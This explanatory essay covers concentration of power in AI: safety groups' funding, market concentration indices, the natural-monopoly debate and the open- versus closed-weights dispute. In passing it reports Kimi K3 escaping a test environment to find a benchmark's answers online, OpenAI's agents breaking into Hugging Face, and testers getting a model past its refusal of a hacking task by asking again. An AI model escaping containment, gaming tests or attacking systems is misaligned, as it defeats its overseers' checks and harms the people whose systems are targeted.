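Many critics suspect that safety groups are too close to the companies they warn about. People worried about AI risk helped found several of the leading laboratories, and some of the groups' money has come from the technology industry. Spitfire News cites a *Politico* report that the Center for AI Safety was lobbying Congress about severe AI harms while taking money from people in the industry. Critics called such groups a "smokescreen" for the biggest companies to get the rules they wanted. The center and the other groups disputed this.

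Safety groups also seek influence. They raise large sums, recruit students, and place like-minded people in government and AI companies. They try to shape the values of AI systems and sometimes argue for keeping research or models private. They may mean well, but to an outsider their behaviour looks much like that of a group that wants to run the world. That looks especially odd from people who warn about concentrated power.

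Defenders of the safety groups point out that no campaign can work without money and access. AI Now also lobbies and courts the press, and the AI companies have far more money and access. Safety groups would do better to rely less on private access to officials and more on persuading the public, because voters can reject an open campaign. The Declaration is a step in that direction, since its organisers excluded the companies, published the text and let anyone ask to join.

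But public campaigns also raise suspicions, as the history of Humans First shows. The group, which signed the Declaration, grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety. Its early money came from Open Philanthropy, whose main funder is Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In March 2026, its meeting in a New York church brought together left-wing organisers and Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show.

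A month later the group reinvented itself as "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, who had helped organise Trump's rally of 6 January 2021. Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that working across the divide was a great idea in theory but "just wasn't going to work". Some of Trump's allies wondered whether the group was "astroturf", a paid campaign posing as a popular one. Kremer replied that the group had taken no money from Moskovitz and that he hadn't given to the Center for AI Safety for several years. White House adviser David Sacks had already called Humans First "a censorship power play", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

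People on the left also worry that their partners in this alliance would enforce any new law. Spitfire News points out that the Trump administration would carry out federal rules and that officials such as Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, could carry out state ones. Humans First supported a Florida bill that would require a parent's permission for children to have accounts with chatbot companions. Enforcing it would probably mean checking everyone's age, and therefore collecting adults' identity documents. A law that takes power from chatbot companies could give the state and the firms that check ages more information about everybody.

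This objection is harder to answer than the one about funding. A safety group can disclose its donors or refuse money, but it can't control who wins the next election. Signatories who agree that a few companies have too much power may still prefer no law to one their opponents would enforce.

### When the companies agree

The heads of the leading AI companies say they share the fear. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said in February 2026 that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in AI, which had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident". Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, adds that Amodei and his six co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

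In August, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he worried that a handful of companies or people would control AI and leave everyone else without a say. He also fears that AI could escape human control, according to *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026). But he thinks this fear could itself lead to concentrated control, because frightened people will "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley takes this as a reference to Amodei, who wants more government regulation.

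Amodei and Altman start from the same fear but reach opposite policies, each of which suits his own company reasonably well. Amodei's would put more weight on the safety work Anthropic is known for, and Altman's would leave OpenAI freer to build. Either could still be right. But if the fear is compatible with both positions, we learn almost nothing about what a chief executive will support from hearing him express it.

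What they give up is more informative. The Anthropic founders' pledge would cost them a great deal of money but not their control of the company. Under Anthropic's plan to go public, a company of the seven founders would hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and they could give away their shares without losing that majority, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). A trust that elects most of the board does limit the founders, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock.

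Obsolete, a newsletter on AI, reports that an industry fund called Leading the Future is spending millions to defeat candidates in the 2026 midterm elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has donated to it. AI money also funded efforts to stop Alex Bores, a New York candidate who wanted to regulate the biggest AI companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, has said that people should "deeply control the future", but campaigns like these make it harder for voters to elect someone who would regulate OpenAI.

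People can also sign the Declaration without giving up much. Mustafa Suleyman, who set up a team at Microsoft in 2025 to pursue what he calls "humanist superintelligence", is now among its most prominent signatories. He may sincerely believe that his version would be safe, but the principle he signed would still require him to wait for scientists to agree and for the public to approve.

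## How concentrated control of AI is today

The Pro-Human AI Declaration rejects AI monopolies, but whether any exist depends on which part of the industry one measures. One company sells most of the world's AI chips, and five own most of the computing power. But several companies compete to build the best models, and users can switch chatbots in a minute.

Competition authorities often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. Squaring the shares makes large firms count for much more than small ones. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, while a market of a hundred firms with 1% each scores 100.

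Suppose that Larkfield, the invented AI company, has 40% of its market and three rivals have 30%, 20% and 10%:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

US authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, and this market is well above that threshold. If a merger in such a market would add more than 100 points, they presume it is illegal unless the companies show otherwise. A merger adds twice the product of the two companies' shares, so merging even the two smallest firms here would add 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points.

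The rule dates from 2023, and the second Trump administration kept it, according to The Global Legal Post. *Two Bridges Too Far*, a critical commentary on the draft, points out that the authorities still have to persuade a court and can rarely do so with market shares alone. The rule also covers only mergers, so it would not apply if Larkfield reached 40% by selling a better product.

### From chips to users

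*Nvidia Dominates AI Chip Markets Amid Rising Demand* (SentiSense) and *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (TechNode, 2026) give chip market shares from the market research firm IDC. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives cloud market shares, and the research group Epoch AI estimates who owns and uses AI compute. The index figures below are based on those shares.

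| Part of the industry | Largest shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips worldwide, 2026 | Nvidia about 81% | At least 6,500 |
| AI chips in China, first half of 2026 | Nvidia 34%, Huawei 28% | At least 1,900 |
| Ownership of AI compute, end of 2025 | Google about 25%; five US companies together 71% | About 1,200 to 1,500 |
| All cloud services, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | About 1,350 |
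| Compute used by five leading AI developers, end of 2025 | OpenAI 28%, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19%, Meta 16%, SpaceXAI 10% | About 2,200 |

The chip market is by far the most concentrated. Estimates of Nvidia's share run from about 70% to 90%, depending on what counts as an AI chip and whether share is measured by units or revenue. Even a 70% share would add 4,900 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Nvidia's profit margin is better evidence of market power. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), Nvidia charges about $30,000 for a top chip and has a margin of 75%, roughly 20 percentage points above its closest competitor's.

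About 150 companies are developing chips to compete with Nvidia's. AMD's quarterly data-centre revenue more than doubled to $6.7 billion, but that is only about a tenth of the profit Nvidia has since made in a quarter. Google has gone furthest in doing without Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google's own chips provide almost four fifths of its AI compute. Huxiu reports that Google and Amazon still spend most of their investment budgets on Nvidia's products, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure for Google.

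In China, US export controls have done what competitors elsewhere could not. They held back Nvidia's sales and left room for Huawei.

Ownership of compute looks much less concentrated on the index, because the 71% owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle is split among the five of them. But their combined share has risen from 63% in early 2024. All Chinese companies together own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad.

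The cloud market has hardly become more concentrated during the AI boom. According to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 61% of the market in the third quarter of 2023 and the same share three years later. Over that time the market grew from $68 billion a quarter to $168 billion. Amazon lost market share to Google, and newcomers such as SpaceX and Anthropic entered the top ten. These figures cover all cloud services, though, and don't separate training AI models from other uses, such as storing payroll records.

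Among developers, measured concentration depends on how the market is defined. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute of the five leading developers. If the market includes only those five, the estimates give a concentration index of about 2,200. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) finds that they probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems for social media, biology models and other uses. If the market includes all AI compute, the five companies contribute only about 330 points to the index. The narrow definition is more relevant to a bank that wants the best available model, and the broad one to a start-up that needs chips.

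Market share is hardest to measure by number of users. OpenAI has around a billion, but many people use several chatbots, so one company's gain need not be another's loss. Revenue would be a better guide if the companies counted it the same way. When a cloud company sells $100 of access to an Anthropic model through its own service, Anthropic records $100 of revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only $20 for a similar sale, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Market shares based on those accounts would overstate Anthropic's share or understate OpenAI's.

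### What the index leaves out

The index is calculated as if rivals were independent, but AI companies own stakes in and rent from each other. In February 2026 Reuters reported that Amazon and Nvidia were investing in OpenAI. Amazon also supplies Anthropic with compute, as does Google, whose Gemini models compete with Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, another competitor, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year.

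Suppose one investor gains full control of the firms with 30% and 20% of Larkfield's market. They are effectively one firm with 50%, and the index is 4,200. If the investor has only a minority stake in each, the official figure stays at 3,000, even though the investor would lose money from a price war between them. The true level of competition is somewhere between what those two figures suggest, and you would have to read the contracts to find out where.

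A shared supplier can also matter more than any company's market share. If Larkfield and its rivals all need chips from one company that can't meet demand, that company decides which of them grows. AI developers are in roughly this position with Nvidia, which in turn relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which also makes chips for Google and AMD. But Nvidia also depends on large customers such as Microsoft. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that four or five customers provide about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

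The index also does not measure political influence. Competitors often want the same thing from lawmakers, as the data-centre industry did in Virginia, and they can fund a joint campaign. Four companies with a 25% share each would score 2,500 whether they lobbied separately or together.

Safety researchers might worry more about which country the owners are in. The five companies that own 71% of AI compute are all American, so one government has authority over all of them. If that government forced them to help a president seize power, it would make little difference that the concentration index was below 1,800.

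### Why AI might be a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more firms could, however they divide the output. Railways are the usual example, since a second track between the same towns is expensive to build and carries few extra passengers.

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has this structure, because a developer pays an enormous amount to train a model and very little to answer each question. Suppose that training costs $1 billion and answering all the market's questions costs $5 billion. Larkfield could serve everyone for $6 billion. If a rival shared the market, both companies would have to pay for training, and the total cost would be $7 billion. If the two then cut their prices to the cost of answering a question, neither would recover its $1 billion, and one would eventually give up.

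Narechania and Sitaraman also argue that a popular model collects more conversations, which its developer can use to improve it and attract more users. A small early lead could then grow until nobody can catch up. They want governments to act before this happens, for example by regulating AI companies' prices and products like those of utilities.

### Why Goldstein and Salib disagree

Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject both arguments in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. They both have ties to the Center for AI Safety and take the risk of extinction seriously, but they consider it a separate question from market power. They want governments to regulate AI's dangers without using tools designed for monopolies. Their argument covers only general-purpose models, and they accept that chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated.

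They begin with fast followers. The cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months, so a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $125 million in two years. Performance also rises slowly with compute. If doubling a model's performance takes a thousand times as much compute, a rival with a tenth of Larkfield's compute could build a model about 80% as good as Larkfield's. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, and less than two years later DeepSeek trained a better model for just over $5 million. By 2026, followers were about four months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

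If this continues, a leading company can charge high prices only for the few things that older or cheaper models can't do. Prices have fallen quickly. During 2025, OpenAI's price for a million tokens of input (roughly 750,000 words) fell from $10 for its o3 model to $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5.

But many customers will pay for the best model even when a cheaper one is nearly as good. A model that is 20% worse may be fine for summarising emails but useless for a programming job where one mistake ruins a day's work. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026.

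Goldstein and Salib also argue that training is cheap compared with what the market will pay. They compare about $1 billion for training with $5 billion for running the model and over $10 billion in revenue. At those figures, several companies could afford to train a model. But the training figure leaves out most of the cost of staying at the frontier, because a developer runs many experiments for every model it releases. Media reports put OpenAI's 2025 cloud computing bill at $16 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that research and training took about half of the company's compute. That suggests a fixed cost of around $8 billion, against revenue of about $13 billion. Once the leader has paid for the research, followers can repeat the result for much less, as DeepSeek did, but this doesn't reduce the leader's costs.

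Goldstein and Salib make a stronger case about feedback from users. Until late 2024, developers improved models mainly by training them on more human-written text. They now rely largely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the developer's software strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A developer therefore needs good problems and a reliable way to check the answers, and it can produce both without users. Too much training on what users like can even do harm, as in 2025, when OpenAI had to deal with a version of its model that flattered people.

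Users still bring in money that companies can spend on compute. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has grown faster than the world's total, which Epoch AI attributes to their growth in revenue and funding. So popularity may still lead to more popularity, even if companies don't train their next models on users' conversations.

Goldstein and Salib's third and last point is that some market power could be useful. A company won't spend billions on research if competitors can copy the result at once, which is why governments grant patents. Citing Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, they suggest that a few leaders with lower-priced competitors close behind may be nearly the best arrangement for innovation. They would therefore leave the market alone for now. This is a reason to tolerate concentration, but it isn't evidence that there is none. It also assumes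 that faster progress is good, which many safety researchers would dispute.

The best evidence that AI is not a natural monopoly is that Google lost its lead. In 2017 it had the money, the data centres and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which its own researchers had just invented. Two start-ups overtook it anyway. They needed Big Tech's money to do so, and critics can fairly say that their success strengthened the large companies that fund and supply them. But a natural monopolist with Google's advantages should not have lost its lead so easily.

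### Whether a lead would last if AI did the research

Google lost its lead while people did the research, and people who change jobs take ideas with them. Meta has reportedly offered engineers as much as $100 million to leave its rivals. If AI did most of the research, a developer could keep the ideas on its own computers.

When AI speeds up research, a leading developer can get further ahead in ability even if its lead in time stays the same. Suppose Larkfield is four months ahead of its closest rival when its AI starts doing research four times as fast as before. The rival reaches the same point four months later, and by then Larkfield has made as much progress as it used to make in sixteen months. Both now work at the faster pace, so the rival is still four months behind, but it is four times as far behind in ability.

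Customers might hardly notice the change, since they would still get a cheap copy of Larkfield's model after four months. It would matter much more to anyone worried about a power grab, because Larkfield's AI might be able to break into computers in ways that its rival's AI could not detect.

The rival could shorten the delay by stealing the model or working out its methods from the outside. Larkfield could lengthen it by using its lead to buy up chips. The delay would also depend on how much compute limits research, because automated researchers still need chips for their experiments. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, Google DeepMind about 1.6 million, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. If compute is the main limit, none of the three could have got far ahead of the others.

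That balance may not last. In a deliberately simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, reaching about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. Such growth would be very hard to sustain, because spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

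Several measures would show whether the leaders are pulling away:

| Measure | If the leaders are pulling away | If others are catching up |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best models and their followers | Grows in ability, even if it stays the same in months | Shrinks in both |
| Share of world compute used by the top two developers | Rises towards 40% | Stays near 20% or falls |
| Price of the newest abilities | Stays high for years | Falls soon after release |
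| Models that developers keep for themselves | Far better than the ones they sell | About as good |

In 2026 the signs were mixed. The followers were four months behind, a gap in ability about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which is noticeable but not overwhelming. The top two developers were increasing their share of compute, and the price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30%. But Epoch AI reports that the record for the largest AI data centre has passed between several companies' sites, and has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Outsiders know least about the models that developers keep for themselves, which public rankings can't include and which would matter most in a power grab.

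### What four rivals would mean for each group

Competition between models weakens one part of the critics' case, because a hospital that can choose between four good suppliers has less to fear from a price rise. But competition does not help people like the wrongly accused claimants in Michigan.

Cheap models could even support the critics' claims about Big Tech. If developers have to sell at cost, they keep little of the money, and more of it may go to the companies that sell them scarce chips and computing power. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that a company elsewhere in the supply chain could take the gains.

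Safety researchers see rival AI companies as a safeguard against a power grab only if their models are close in ability. Similar market shares are not enough, because four companies could each have a quarter of the customers while one of them kept a far stronger model to itself.

Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which four AI companies have no monopoly power but are immensely powerful in other ways. By 2045, the world economy has grown to $672 trillion a year, and the four companies have automated about 6% of it. Each takes in $10 trillion a year but keeps only 1% as profit because competition is so fierce.

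A competition authority and some critics who worry about prices might be content with that market, but safety researchers would have good reason not to be. A company with a 1% profit margin that spent an extra 2% of its revenue on safety tests would lose money unless its three rivals did the same.

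## Whether open weights spread power

If a few companies own the best AI models, one remedy is for developers to publish their models' weights, so that anyone with suitable chips can run the models. Supporters expect this to break up the power of the leading companies. Some critics of Big Tech reply that it barely reduces that power, and many AI safety researchers fear that it gives everyone dangerous abilities.

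### The case for release

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers. At the time, some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter, according to Scott (2026) in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*.

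The signatories argue that competition keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". A hospital that uses a closed model sends its data to the developer's service and pays whatever the developer charges. With open weights, it can run the model on its own machines and adapt it to its records. If it rents machines instead and the cloud company raises its prices, the hospital can move the model to another provider.

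No one can take an open model away from users who have already downloaded it. In June 2026 the US government restricted the distribution of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which alarmed their foreign customers. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a newsletter column from that month, blames both the government and Anthropic for showing how easily they could control what others do with frontier models. A hospital that had downloaded an open model could have kept using it.

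Mistral, the French developer, has built its business on this fear. When it published the weights of Large 4 in October, it promised customers "the power to own, customize, and control their AI". *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was courting businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. Mistral also argues that closed developers will gain far too much power unless most people build on open models. In September it accused some competitors of using calls for regulation to strengthen their market position, according to Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026).

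Outsiders can also inspect an open model. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI, need access to weights for some of their safety work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this need and praises open models as a dependable base that no provider can change.

But weights alone don't reveal how a developer made a model. Forethought's audits for hidden loyalties would also need the training data and code, which a typical open release doesn't provide in full. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable releases it examined came with the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, accused Mistral of "open-washing" because it called an earlier model open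 source while keeping the data secret.

Users of open weights may still need permission, because some releases have restrictive licences. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, attached one to its Kimi K3 model, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Criminals would ignore such a licence, so it would mainly restrict law-abiding users such as hospitals.

Many signatories of the July letter would profit from what they recommend. They include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, four of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, and Nvidia, which sells most of the chips. These signatories all gain when more people run AI, whoever made the model. OpenAI also signed, although it doesn't release the weights of its best models. The signatories' interests don't make their argument wrong, but may explain why they ask the government to give start-ups and researchers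 more access to compute without questioning who owns it.

### The case against release

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a user, repair a faulty safeguard or withdraw the model. It can do none of this once the weights are public. Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI says that people with the weights can often undo this training easily. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal without undoing the training, by asking again a few times.

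Dangerous abilities also tend to come with useful ones. A programmer or model that can find security flaws to fix can usually find flaws to exploit. The makers of the Firefox browser publish fixes for security flaws before every user has received the update, and anyone who understands a fix can work out where the flaw was. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

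The signatories accept that modified copies are hard to trace, but argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the same Chinese developer, to help defend itself during the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated. He says that hospitals can't change tactics in a week as ransomware gangs can, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

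In a July statement on Anthropic's website, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also doubted that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to organise. Whether wide access favours defenders probably depends on the field. A software company can use an open model to find flaws in its own code and release a fix within days, which isn't possible for the human immune system.

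Releasing a model's weights has mixed effects on the danger of a power grab. It prevents a chief executive or president from having exclusive access to that model, and it lets rivals search the model for hidden loyalties. But one of Forethought's main safeguards is to train AI to refuse illegal orders, and a president who wanted robots that would obey such orders could pay engineers to remove the refusal training from an open model.

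### Marginal risk and the Kimi experiment

People often judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do. Suppose hackers using existing tools break into 100 hospitals a year, and a new open model would raise this to 130. The marginal risk is the 30 additional break-ins. If hospitals could also use the model to prevent 40 of the 130 attacks, the total would fall to 90 and the release would do more good than harm.

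In October 2026, Moonshot AI published figures that allow an unusually concrete test of the idea. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at hacking. It traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises in later training. It removed both before the open release but kept ordinary programming tasks. Moonshot said it did not want to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

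Moonshot then compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the test, which used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to run code of its own choosing on the target. The table also includes two scores for other open models from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

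| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled K3.1 Pro's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. It scored below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which it would have beaten by almost five points without the cuts. So K3.1 Pro gave little new hacking ability to someone who could already download V4.1-Flash, at least on this test. It still scored almost 48 points higher than K3 had about three months earlier.

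Marginal risk therefore depends heavily on what a model is compared with. If five developers release models one after another, each scoring five points above the last, no single release adds much, but together they add 25 points. Moonshot also justified its release by saying that K3.1 Pro was still weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. But an open model can add risk even when it is slightly weaker, because the company behind a closed model can ban a hacker, while Moonshot can't ban anyone from using a downloaded copy.

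Moonshot tested the model as released, but a hacker might modify it before using it. Someone with enough chips could retrain it on the missing material. That would take money and skill, so removing that material probably deters amateurs more than governments.

This family of models raised other worries besides hacking skill. Constantin reports that in August the earlier K3 escaped from a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. When Moonshot discovers behaviour like this, it can change the model it runs on its own servers, but not the copies that other people have downloaded.

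### How far open models are behind

The leading open models are a few months behind the leading closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap from the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open model's score. On 3 December 2026 he found a gap of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it will grow until someone releases a better open model.

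AISI separately estimated the gap in hacking ability in July. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, did the same in October.

| Ability | Leading open model | Developer's country | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 93 days |
| General, US models only, December | Amazon Ergo | United States | 177 days |
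| Hacking, July | GLM-5.2 | China | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October | GLM-5.3 | China | 6 to 7 months |

The two hacking estimates come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap grew between July and October. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and concluded that it was narrowing. But it warned that open models might not repeat the large jumps that two closed models had made in April 2026. According to The Decoder, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on hacking.

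All these estimates compare open models with closed models that are available to the public. If companies have much better models that they keep to themselves, the true gap is larger. Public benchmarks may also overstate how well open models perform relative to closed ones, since comparisons based on private tests have found a gap almost twice as long.

A gap of some months between the best closed models and open ones gives defenders time to prepare. AISI describes it as a window in which people with access to the best closed models can repair systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. But people who hope open models will limit the power of the leading companies want the gap to be as short as possible.

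Chinese developers lead in open-weight models by about three months, and their models are widely used. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. The OpenRouter figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so they describe developers' habits better than the public's.

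An American hospital that wants the best free model will probably choose a Chinese one. If it runs the model on its own machines, the developer can't read its records or switch the model off. But the hospital depends on the developer to publish the next version, and it can't easily find out what the developer trained the model to say or avoid. Open weights have clearly shifted some power from American companies, partly to users and partly to Chinese companies, whose government many AI safety researchers fear.

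Amodei says bans on Chinese open models would not address his main fear, which is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the US. The most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army. He wants the US to keep powerful chips out of China and to stop industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. The signatories of the July letter defend distillation as a normal technique but accept targeted action against unlawful copying.

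Amodei thinks distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, helps Chinese developers stay within a few months of American ones. If he is right, open models get some of their strength from closed ones, and a company that stopped selling its best model would also slow down its open rivals, because they could no longer train on its answers.

### The same weights with 10 chips and with 100,000

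Equal access to a model doesn't give people equal use of it. Suppose a hospital and Larkfield, the invented AI company, both have the weights of the same open model, and running one copy takes ten chips. The hospital, which has ten chips, can run one copy, while Larkfield, which has 100,000, can run 10,000.

If one copy can check one large program a day for security flaws, Larkfield can check 10,000 programs in a day. The hospital would need more than 27 years to check that many. Larkfield could also use its copies to help build a better model, and then decide not to release it.

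The hospital is still much better off than before the release, when it couldn't run the model at all. If it only wants to summarise its doctors' notes, one copy may be enough, and it hardly matters that Larkfield has 9,999 more. Release therefore helps most with tasks that need only a few copies. Unfortunately, a small group that wants to design a single weapon may also need only a few. Release does least to reduce the power of a company or government whose advantage comes from running AI on a very large scale.

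Amodei (2026) made a similar argument on X on 15 August, in an exchange with Gavin Baker about regulation and the concentration of power. He wrote that open weights help somewhat but "simply shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips". He thought these were roughly the frontier companies and perhaps the hardware suppliers. He preferred rules that constrain the frontier companies while leaving room for open models.

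Amodei sells access to closed models, so he has a reason to play down open ones. But some of the best-known critics of Big Tech reached much the same conclusion before he did. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West accepted that open models can be more transparent and easier to reuse and build on. They argued that openness alone doesn't change the concentration of power, because a few companies still control the compute and much of the data, and can pay for the human labour that AI needs.

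They also pointed out that large companies can profit from other people's open work. Most AI developers use free software tools that Meta or Google created. When outsiders build on these tools, their work fits easily into the two companies' systems, and the companies can use any improvements. The critics therefore regard talk of "open" AI as a way for some of the largest companies to argue against regulation while appearing to oppose monopoly.

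Scott applies this suspicion to the letters of July 2026. Four days after the Open Weights letter, employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international slowdown. Scott thinks the two letters together point towards "a two-tier arrangement", in which customisable models would spread through the whole economy while a small circle of companies kept the most advanced models and helped write the rules for them.

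OpenAI and Google fit this description fairly well, since both signed the Open Weights letter and keep their best models closed. But the letters were not a joint plan. Companies signed the first, though Anthropic did not, and employees organised the second. Amodei also says his preferred form of slowdown would hold back only the very best models, which would let open developers catch up.

There is some evidence that open models take business from the owners of compute. On 3 August, DeepSeek overtook Google as the most requested developer on OpenRouter, where Google had led for 51 weeks. Mozilla reports that the price of using a model as good as GPT-4 fell about sixtyfold in 45 months. The best open model was three points behind the best closed model on a general index, and a model that fits on a single server was only ten points behind.

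Falling costs make the same notes cheaper for the hospital each year, but they don't help it catch up with Larkfield, which can also run more copies for the same money. Compute also remains an obstacle for ordinary users. In a survey of about 1,400 developers, 27% named the cost of infrastructure or compute as a major difficulty with open models, more than any other problem. Many of them will rent chips from a cloud company, and so pay one of the firms that openness was supposed to free them from.

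Open weights do even less for people who have no say in how others use AI on them. If Michigan had built its benefit-fraud system on an open model, the state could have adapted the model privately and accused 60,000 residents without anyone's permission. An expert working for one of those residents could have studied the original weights, but the resident would still have needed a right to see the state's changes and the data it put in.

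### Choices between open and closed

Developers have several options between publishing a model immediately and keeping it secret forever. These options keep some of the benefits of release while reducing the danger.

| Arrangement | Who can run the model independently | Who can inspect the weights | Whether the developer can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher access | Nobody, or approved researchers | Approved researchers | Yes |
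| Delayed release | Everyone, after the delay | Testers first, then everyone | Only during the delay |
| Release below a danger threshold | Everyone, for weaker models | Everyone, for weaker models | Only the stronger models |
| Immediate release | Everyone | Everyone | No |

Delayed release is the simplest option. In 2019, OpenAI published its GPT-2 language model in stages over nine months, starting with the smallest version, while it watched for misuse. The delays in 2026 were much shorter. Mistral planned about three weeks of testing with developers, security specialists and governments before publishing the weights of Large 4, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Moonshot set aside twelve days for K3.1 Pro.

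Three weeks is enough time to find an embarrassing fault and warn some software companies, but far too short for most hospitals to replace old computers. Mistral also used the time for more training and reported that the final model refused 97% of malicious hacking requests, up from 95% for the preview. This helps against careless users of the standard model, but anyone who has the weights can try to remove the refusals.

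Researcher access preserves outside inspection with much less danger than open weights. AISI's staff could search for hidden goals in a model that criminals never receive. But this arrangement spreads knowledge about powerful models more than it spreads power. Researchers would again need permission, which a developer could refuse to a hostile critic or withdraw after an unwelcome finding, and a business that wants to own its AI would gain nothing.

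A danger threshold would let developers publish harmless models and hold back those that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Amodei wants mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with weaker models from start-ups and universities exempt. He expects the tests to show whether openness adds risk in a given case. For this to work, he says, China would have to take part, since anyone can download a model released there.

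The threshold could be fixed or could move with the frontier, and the choice greatly affects how concentrated power becomes. Suppose a government forbids open models from being more capable than today's best closed model. This protects against misuse, but if closed models keep improving, the best legal open model will be at least two years behind them in two years. If the government instead lets open models follow closed ones after six months, the gap stays at six months, which protects against concentration, but people can freely download increasingly dangerous systems. No single date or score can protect against both misuse and concentration. Whoever sets the limit also gains the power to block a release.

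### Disagreements within each group

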